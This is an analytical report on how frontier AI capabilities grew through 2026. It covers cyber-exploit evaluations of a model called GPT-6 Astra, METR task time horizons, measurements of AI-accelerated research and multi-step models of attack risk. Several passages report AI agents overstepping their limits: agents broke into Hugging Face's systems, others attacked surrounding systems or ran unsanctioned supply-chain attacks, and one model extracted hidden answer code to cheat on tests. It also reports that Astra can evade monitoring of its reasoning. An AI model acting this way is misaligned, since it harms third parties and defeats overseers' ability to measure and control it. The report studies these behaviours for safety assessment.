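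In July, OpenAI agents taking a different exploit test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it secured its training systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra had met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra had met it, and released the model two days later.

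OpenAI went from doubt to a firm conclusion in 25 days. In biology, it had spent 14 months treating models as High without confirming that any had reached that level. The cyber conclusion came faster largely because OpenAI could watch Astra attempt what the company was worried about.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI warned that this score may be inflated, because the benchmark uses old flaws that Astra could have learned about in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded with a different published one it remembered.

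OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On these flaws, Astra ran code of its choice much more often than Sol and wrote far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Astra could not have remembered them, because nobody had published them.

In the most realistic test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra worked at its highest effort setting, with up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working exploit for the browser, but the experts found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the exploit to the public version in another 12 hours. On the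 operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

Irregular tested Astra separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on long attack scenarios and on Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, which uses current software and devices with no planted flaws. These gains appear below with three other comparisons with Sol. The reverse-engineering and sandbox results come from OpenAI.

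| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber challenges solved | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking out of software like OpenAI's own protective layers | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Evading detection, average success | 51% | 52% |

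Astra's gains were uneven. On FrontierCyber, its success rate on challenges Irregular had labelled easy was 63 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also showed no improvement at evading detection, the weakness the NCSC had pointed out in March.

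Irregular's finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser and operating-system results. The two organisations may have used different targets, budgets or standards for "fully hardened". For example, one of Irregular's successful browser attacks was tested without a protective layer that ordinary users have. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break the public version of a browser, so such attacks are possible. But results from one browser and one operating system are weak evidence of how often Astra would succeed elsewhere.

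### Safeguards and delays

OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards on 7 August, before deciding whether Astra was Critical. It moved tests into isolated environments, restricted network access and encrypted the model's weights. It also started monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training, with staff on call to stop dangerous activity. OpenAI put off work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules.

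The training delays lasted longer than the first two-week pause. OpenAI held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted the main one only on 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. Even so, less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release.

OpenAI wanted to prevent both misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself. To reduce misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In a test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access later through a programme for defenders.

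To deal with unauthorised actions, OpenAI added monitors that can pause or stop a task. However, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can sometimes evade monitoring of its reasoning when testers tell it to. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard exploit problem, as had happened with Hugging Face. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

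### A new kind of ability or a further step

The best argument that Astra can do a new kind of thing is that it completed exploits against both of OpenAI's hardened software targets without advice. Sol never completed one against hardened software, even with people redirecting its work. If Astra's result holds for other software, a shortage of experts no longer limits the number of attacks.

Another explanation is that Astra does the same work more efficiently. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. As with Astra's protein designs, a steady gain in efficiency can look like a new ability when every run has a fixed budget. One way to check is to give the older model more tokens and see whether it catches up. In the reverse-engineering test, which comes close to this check, Sol used about four times as many output tokens as Astra and still solved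 far fewer problems, so efficiency is only part of the difference.

Still, Sol had gained partial control of hardened targets, and both Sol and GPT-5.5 had found serious zero-days in Irregular's tests. Astra's success also depended on time. The experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped the browser test after 24 hours, and a 40-hour limit would have ended it just before Astra broke the public version. OpenAI also replaced the expert-led test that Sol had failed with a new set-up for Astra, so comparing Sol's zero successes with Astra's two is not a controlled comparison.

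In Irregular's tests on an earlier version of FrontierCyber, GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 challenges (about 5 per cent) and Sol solved 19 of 197 (about 10 per cent). On the later version, Sol solved 15 per cent and Astra 38 per cent. Irregular had changed the set in between, so the two pairs don't form one series, but the second increase was clearly larger, which doesn't fit a smooth curve with equal steps well.

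The evidence fits an unusually large step better than a wholly new ability. Astra could finish work that Sol could only start, but it still failed against the hardest targets in Irregular's tests. Cyber test results also rose sharply in April 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes that month's gains, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as some of the largest AISI had seen since testing began. Yet GPT-5.5 crossed no new OpenAI cyber threshold, because the company rated it High, like its predecessors since February. If OpenAI's thresholds had matched the sharpest changes in test results, a model should have crossed one in April.

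### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies were using AI in serious attacks before OpenAI rated any model High. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, describe two campaigns that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in about a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Jackson and colleagues see AI's shift from assisting attackers to working almost autonomously as a turning point. They also argue that developers' thresholds are only weakly connected to such evidence, and recommend models that combine test results with data on what attackers do.

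In other cases, AI has mainly lowered the skill attackers need. Jackson and colleagues mention people with no expertise in cryptography who sell ransomware, and North Korean operatives with minimal coding ability who use AI to keep engineering jobs at large American companies. Government agencies in the EU and the US have also warned that attackers use AI to develop malware, improve scams and look for software flaws.

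Most of this looks like the harm that OpenAI's High level describes, in which AI amplifies existing kinds of attack. These cases don't show what attackers could do with a Critical model, because they date from before January 2026 and OpenAI released Astra that September. AISI found in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber. If the same gap applied to Astra, attackers who rely on open models would get comparable abilities between January and April 2027. Harm may therefore come later than a jump in capability and rise more gradually, as different attackers get hold of the models and learn to use them.

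The share of known software flaws that attackers exploit is another possible sign of harm, but harm can rise while that share stays constant. Suppose attackers exploit 1 in 100 of the flaws that researchers record each year. If AI helps researchers record 40,000 flaws instead of 20,000 and the share stays the same, attackers exploit 400 flaws instead of 200. The damage wouldn't necessarily double, since one flaw in a popular program can matter more than hundreds in obscure ones.

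### The same models in defenders' hands

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. If whoever finds the flaw reports it, the developers can fix it before anyone uses it in an attack. So a jump in the ability to find flaws need not cause a jump in harm, and could even reduce harm.

OpenAI used this argument for broad access when it released Sol. It judged that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets, so defenders gained more than attackers. Astra was better at carrying out such attacks, which weakened the argument, and OpenAI responded by limiting access. The limits also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

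Giving defenders the strongest models first is one way to reduce that drawback. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have comparable tools without safeguards. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and may be shrinking. Once developers publish a model's weights, they cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish its weights in July, could already attack small, weakly defended networks without help.

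Even with early access, defenders who find a flaw still have to write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it, and each published fix helps attackers see what was wrong. Suppose a company installs fixes 30 days after they come out, and attackers need 25 days to turn a fix into an exploit. The company is exposed for 5 days. If a better model cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the exposure grows to 25 days. If the company then uses similar models to test and install fixes within 4 days, it is no longer exposed to this kind of attack, even though the attackers' model is just as capable as before.

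There is little evidence on whether attackers or defenders are gaining more from AI. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct many thousands of actions by the intruding agents, and reported that this took hours instead of days. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that there is no comparable measurement of people doing the same work, and no common measure of speed for attack and defence. Large organisations can probably adopt such tools quickly, but a small hospital with old equipment and one technician may still need months to install a fix. The same advance in AI could therefore make large organisations safer and the hospital easier to attack.

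## What tests of autonomy and AI research show across model generations

A model that can finish long technical projects without help could take over parts of AI research, including building its successor. Evaluators therefore measure the length of the tasks models can complete. Developers also test research skills directly and check whether their own progress has sped up.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

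METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures each task's length by timing skilled professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average and are paid to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

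METR runs a model six times on each task and has reviewers look for cheating. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the model's time horizon at 50 per cent success, the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\ln h - \ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the fraction equals one half. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two reduces a model's odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

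Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent success and 70 minutes at 80 per cent, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a personal site's reading of METR's data file. When $p = 0.8$, $(t/h)^k = 0.25$. Since 70 minutes is 0.097 of 12 hours, $k = \ln 0.25 / \ln 0.097 \approx 0.59$. The curve then predicts success on about 70 per cent of three-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

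A 12-hour time horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, though the model usually finishes much faster. Success rates can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

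METR times people who are new to the project, like freelancers or recent hires, on tasks with clear goals that software can check. Models do worse on messier work. A 12-hour time horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model could replace an experienced researcher for a day and a half.

### Steady growth up to the limit of the tasks

METR's current fit has the time horizon doubling every 129 days since 2023, with a 95 per cent interval from 104 to 158 days. That is about sevenfold growth a year, or between fivefold and elevenfold over the interval. The estimates for single models are much less precise:

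| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% (95% interval) | Time horizon at 80% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
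| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

AISI placed Mythos Preview's cyber results well above trend, so the model is a natural place to look for a break in time horizons. At METR's doubling rate, two months of progress multiply a time horizon by about 1.4, which would take Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 16.6. Mythos Preview's estimate of 17.4 hours is almost exactly on trend. At 80 per cent success, the same calculation from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best earlier model, gives about 2.1 hours, compared with an estimate of 3.1 for Mythos Preview. That looks more like a jump, but 2.1 hours is well inside the estimate's interval.

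METR has few tasks long enough to measure more capable models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and it regards time horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The interval for the 71-hour estimate is 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust, and used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

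As of October 2026, METR's data file had no estimate for any frontier model released after Mythos Preview. The existing estimates show steady exponential growth up to April, but a jump since then could have gone unmeasured.

One later result looks like a break. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task Astra can solve without first writing out its reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. However, Astra was close to the test's upper limit, and its clearest gains were on puzzles that require many steps in sequence. Solving a half-hour puzzle without written reasoning is also much less demanding than running a research project.

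### Tests of research skills

OpenAI tests research ability more directly by asking models to fix broken experiments, speed up code for its own hardware, train a small language model quickly, improve an existing model, and compete in machine-learning contests. It introduced this set of tests with GPT-5.6, partly because models were close to the maximum score on an older test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in the family below the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

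The debugging test uses 41 real faults from OpenAI's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 32 out of 41 (78.05 per cent), a meaningful improvement on Sol but still below the company's indicative threshold for High. Two months later, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating. The September model had only nine faults left to fix, so the test can't measure how far newer models surpass it.

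In the test of training a small model, the score is the percentage of baseline training time that the tested AI's changes save. The best human solution scores 72.4 per cent, so training runs about 3.6 times as fast. Doubling that speed would raise the score by 14 points, to 86, and doubling it again would add 7. Steady proportional gains in speed therefore look like a slowdown in the scores. Astra scored higher than Sol, but OpenAI cautions that results from this small set-up do not show that a model can design and run training at the frontier.

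METR studied a long-running public effort to train a similar small model as fast as possible. The Decoder reported that people made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The average gain was about 4 per cent, so the large overall speedup came from many small steps. METR estimated that each percentage point took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It also had six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised version, and their contributions were small.

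Google expects any acceleration of AI research to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows rather than from a model alone. If that is right, testing one model alone may understate how much AI is speeding up research.

By February 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR. In a review published that May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was small, its framing was problematic, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could replace researchers.

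In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers and on the expected trendline. It concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold either. In September, it described Fable 5.1's ability to accelerate research as "in line with current trends".

A model can be on trend even when progress has become much faster, if the trend includes other recent models. Suppose an index gained 10 points a year until 2025 and has gained 20 a year since. A new model that continues the recent line is on trend, even though progress is twice as fast as it was before 2025. A developer has to compare the current pace with the pace in an earlier period to detect an acceleration.

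### Surveys and code output

Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are hard to trust. Respondents to a May survey by METR (2026) reported a median threefold gain in speed, but a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. They thought AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew that people's impressions of their productivity had differed from measurements in the past.

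A controlled trial should avoid this problem, but in METR's (2026) trial, more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. Their absence probably made the estimated speed-up too low. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably tell how long each task had taken.

Companies can also count output. At Anthropic, contributors were producing on average eight times as much code as before. In July, METR (2026) worked out what that implies for researchers, who also do other things. Let $\beta$ be the share of their time that they used to spend on coding, $g$ the speed-up in coding, and $\sigma$ a measure of how easily extra code can make up for less of their other work. The overall uplift is

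$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

As $\sigma$ approaches 1, this becomes $U = g^{\beta}$, where $g$ is the eightfold rise in code. If researchers used to spend 30 per cent of their time coding, $U = 8^{0.3} \approx 1.9$; if they spent half, $U \approx 2.8$. METR found that other values of $\sigma$ change the answer little. So eight times as much code may make a researcher only two or three times as productive, and that assumes the extra code is as useful as the old.

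### What doubled progress means

Even a real doubling of researchers' productivity would not meet Anthropic's test for "dramatic acceleration", which is about the pace of AI progress. Anthropic defines doubled progress as a year in which AI advances as much as it would in two years at the baseline pace. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, which together equal a ninefold increase in computing, or what Anthropic calls a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubled progress would therefore mean an effective scaleup of about $9 \times 9 = 81$-fold in one year.

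Because these gains multiply, the pace of progress is the growth of their logarithm, and $\ln 81 = 2 \ln 9$. The table shows what could happen if AI doubled researchers' productivity while computing power still grew threefold:

| Case | Computing | Algorithms | Combined | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline year | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1.0 |
| Doubled productivity makes algorithmic progress 1.4 times as fast | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
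| Doubled productivity makes algorithmic progress twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic progress is three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2.0 |

The second row allows for diminishing returns, which are likely when researchers compete for the same computers or pursue overlapping ideas. It assumes that algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of productivity, so researchers would have to become nine times as productive to triple that progress. An eightfold rise in code output could therefore fall well short of the threshold.

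### Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

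The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), though estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. In Anthropic's ninefold example, a 1.9-fold speed-up would mean a 65-fold scale-up in a year, with an interval from 27-fold to about 470-fold.

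The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than rivals' models.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

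In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

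METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's findings that it already had. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

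They disagree mainly about how to apply a precise line to an imprecise estimate. The interval from METR's data, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and nothing suggests that research works differently just above 2 than just below it. The wording favours Cotra's reading, because Anthropic counts expected as well as observed acceleration, and AI's role needs only to be plausible. But the baseline is Anthropic's fastest sustained progress without much help from AI, and the doubling must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, which is the condition most relevant to a real change in risk.

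### Why AI research could pass a real turning point

Better AI can speed up the research that produces better AI, which gives this domain a feedback loop that biology and cyber mostly lack. In a simple model, $S$ is the level of AI capability, measured on a scale such as effective computing power, and

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = cS^f.$$

The exponent $f$ describes how strongly better AI speeds up further progress, and $c$ covers everything else. Dividing the equation by $S$ gives the proportional growth rate, $cS^{f-1}$. If $f$ is below 1, that rate falls as AI improves, so growth is slower than exponential. If $f$ is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If $f$ is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and $S$ would reach infinity in a finite time. In reality some other limit would prevent this, but progress could become extremely fast before then.

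Each doubling of $S$ takes $2^{1-f}$ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go as follows:

| $f$ | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Total time for the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.9 months | 11.2 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 30 months |
| 1.1 | 4.5 months | 3.2 months | 26 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 months | 8 days | 17 months |

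Successive doublings take longer when $f$ is just below 1 and less time when it is just above 1, but the two cases look almost the same at first. The first two doublings take 12.4 months when $f$ is 0.9 and 11.6 months when it is 1.1. METR's estimate of the time horizon's doubling time has an interval of about 20 per cent on either side, so it is too imprecise to detect this difference.

The exponent can also change. While people do nearly all the research, a better model adds little to the speed of progress. As models take over more of the work, each improvement adds more research effort, so $f$ could rise gradually from 0.9 to 1.1. The growth rate would not jump when $f$ passed 1, so developers could pass a real turning point without a jump in capability or any test score, and recognise it only later, when doublings kept getting shorter.

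METR compared how well different curves fitted the time horizons of models released up to early 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date, as the model does when $f$ is above 1. This is decent evidence against strong feedback in those years, but we can infer little from it about weak feedback, or about the period since AI began to do much of the work.

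### Computing power and experiments as bottlenecks

The main objection to this model is that research also requires experiments, and a large one can occupy thousands of chips for weeks however quickly a model wrote the code. Suppose a research project spends 40 per cent of its time on thinking and coding and 60 per cent waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes $0.04 + 0.6 = 0.64$ of its former time and runs about 1.6 times as fast. With infinitely fast thinking and coding, it would run only about 1.7 times as fast. Further improvements in AI then add almost nothing, so $f$ falls well below 1 and the acceleration levels off.

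AI might also loosen this limit. If researchers spend most of their time on ideas that fail, as they did in the public training effort METR studied, a model with better judgement could run fewer useless experiments. Faster code, which OpenAI tests for, also lets the same chips run more experiments. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and researchers can find that out only by running a large experiment.

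In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from early 2026, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. That fits METR's view that other factors contributed more in late 2025 than they do now. Lorica reports that by the autumn, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the idea that limits on computing power have already stopped the feedback, at least at Anthropic. It doesn't show that the feedback could continue for several years, because a bottleneck like the one in the example limits progress only after AI has sped up everything else.

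### A faster trend at one company

This evidence most likely reflects a shift to a faster trend of progress at Anthropic. METR's time horizons show no break up to April 2026, and the 1.4 figure for all developers is too small to establish that the whole field has sped up as much as Anthropic. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra shows that the model crossed a chosen level of research assistance, but it doesn't show that the pace of progress broke from its earlier trend.

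METR's main estimate compares the average pace of progress before October 2025 with the average pace since. A ratio of about 2 could result from either a single step up to a new steady pace or an acceleration that is still under way. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If it was a single step, progress continues at twice the old pace. Another year of comparable measurements could help distinguish the two possibilities, if METR and the developers can build tasks long enough to measure the new models.

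## How gradual gains in capability can change the risk of harm

Harm depends not only on how capable models are but also on how many people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. A smooth rise in capability can therefore produce a slow, steep or sudden rise in harm, so even a perfect measure of how fast models are improving would not show how fast the danger is growing.

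### Attempts, success and damage

For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

$$E = N \times P \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the average damage from a success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000, the expected harm is $10 million. To find how much of the harm comes from AI, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate $E$ for each kind of attack with and without AI, then add up the differences.

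A model can raise all three factors. It raises $N$ if it writes scam emails by the thousand, or enables attacks by people who would not otherwise have tried. It raises $P$ by supplying a skill the attacker lacks, and $h$ by helping a gang target richer victims. Because the factors multiply, moderate gains in each can produce a large increase in harm. If a model raises each factor by 50%, the $10 million becomes about $34 million.

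The factors can also affect each other. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that a better chance of success may attract more attackers. If attempts rise in proportion to the success rate, doubling that rate quadruples the harm. Once AI can run attacks by itself, the number of attempts may depend more on what the AI can do than on how many criminals there are.

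### Ten steps and one obstacle

Most serious attacks take several steps, and failure at any of them can end the attempt. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps and the attacker completes each with probability $p$, so that $P = p^{10}$. The table follows a series of models that each halve the failure rate of the one before:

| Success at each step | Success at all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
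| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.975 | 0.78 |

As the success rate at each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, overall success rises more than fivefold. The increase is steep but continuous, since a model at 0.85 would succeed about 20 per cent of the time, between the rates for 0.80 and 0.95. It also gets steeper as models improve. One more percentage point at every step adds 1.4 points to overall success at 0.80 and almost 7 at 0.95.

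Now suppose the model cannot help with one of the ten steps, perhaps because that step requires a material that suppliers sell only to vetted customers. The attacker's chance of completing that step stays at 0.05 however good the model gets.

| Success at the other nine steps | Overall, with the obstacle | Overall, if the tenth step becomes as easy as the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.7% | 11% |
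| 0.90 | 1.9% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 3.2% | 60% |

While the obstacle remains, three generations of models add only 2.5 percentage points to overall success. Even perfect performance on the other nine steps would raise it only to 5 per cent. If the obstacle then disappears, overall success rises from 3 to 60 per cent. This case most resembles a jump in harm, but the size of the increase depends on the earlier improvements. If the obstacle had disappeared when the other steps were at 0.80, overall success would have reached only 11 per cent.

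A supplier that stopped checking its customers could cause the same leap as a new model. An obstacle can also weaken gradually. If the chance of getting past it doubles with each generation, from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, the overall chance of success also doubles each time, from about 3 to 6, 13 and 25 per cent. This growth is fast, but it gives some warning.

Anterola and colleagues think biology currently resembles the case with an obstacle. AI helps most with information, while other stages depend on materials and practical skill, so large gains in knowledge may hardly change the overall risk. In the 2025 laboratory trial, few novices completed the core tasks with or without models, which fits this view. But Anterola and colleagues call the reassurance "time-limited", because automated laboratories and biological design tools may turn some physical obstacles into problems that AI can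 solve.

Developers should therefore pay most attention to tests of the hardest step, even if the average score across all steps is easier to measure. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives a cybersecurity example. If attackers without AI usually fail at lateral movement (spreading further after a break-in) and models help greatly with it, developers can aim extra safeguards at that ability.

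### Shared failures, retries and other routes

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact chance of completing them all, even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability assumes the attacker has completed all the earlier steps. However, evaluators often test steps separately, and multiplying the average success rates from those tests can badly understate the risk.

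Suppose that half of all attackers complete each step of a ten-step attack 99 per cent of the time and the other half 61 per cent of the time. The skilled half succeed at the whole attack 90 per cent of the time and the rest almost never do, so the overall success rate is about 46 per cent. Using the average step rate of 80 per cent for everyone would give only 11 per cent. Failures can also share a cause. If success at every step depends on understanding the target, and 80 per cent of attackers understand it, the overall rate is 80 per cent.

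Retries help the attacker too. With two independent tries at each step, a model at 0.80 per step completes the attack 66 per cent of the time instead of 11 per cent. The curve still has a steep part, but weaker models reach it. With 20 tries, the attacker overcomes even the obstacle at 0.05 in 64 per cent of cases. Retries help this much only if failures are random and trying again takes little effort or risk. Someone who lacks the manual skill for a procedure may fail in the same way 20 times, and an intruder who sets off an alarm may not get a second try.

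An attacker may also have more than one way past an obstacle. If the attacker can try three independent routes that each work 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14 per cent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* distinguishes this from the case where the attacker can try only one route, and extra routes help only if one of them is better. Whether an obstacle limits harm therefore depends on how many ways around it there are, which an outsider may not know.

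### Attackers who differ, and attackers who are few

All these examples treat attackers as alike or divide them into two groups. In reality, a model that gets one person past their last obstacle may be useless to someone less skilled and unnecessary for an expert. Suppose the model ability that attackers need in order to succeed averages 100 on some scale, and successive models gain 8 points. The table shows the share of attackers who can succeed when their needs vary widely (a standard deviation of 15 points) and when they are nearly the same (2 points):

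| Model's ability | Needs vary widely | Needs nearly the same |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 21% | 0% |
| 96 | 39% | 2% |
| 104 | 61% | 98% |
| 112 | 79% | 100% |

If attackers need different things from a model, they become able to carry out attacks at different times, and the number of capable attackers rises gradually. That number can jump with a single generation of models if nearly all attackers need the same thing. Ordinary cybercrime is probably closer to the gradual case because it involves many kinds of criminals and victims. A jump is more plausible for a few well-funded teams that all lack the same rare specialist.

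Very few people want to kill thousands of others, which limits $N$ even if a model makes many people capable of it. Suppose one person in five million would try. If only 10,000 specialists have the ability, the expected number of attackers is 0.002. If a model extends the ability to 10 million people, the expected number is two. Expected harm can still rise smoothly as more people become capable, but actual harm would come in occasional catastrophes separated by long quiet periods.

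The historical record is a poor guide to the level of capability at which risk starts to climb, because a decade without a mass-casualty attack can be likely even after the annual risk has more than doubled. If the chance of an attack is 2 per cent a year, the probability of a decade without one is 82 per cent. If the chance rises to 5 per cent a year, that probability is still 60 per cent.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

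The way chances of success multiply across many steps is also central to the dispute over whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported that GPT-3 models scored near zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did not improve until 68 billion, so the sudden gain came at a different size in each model family.

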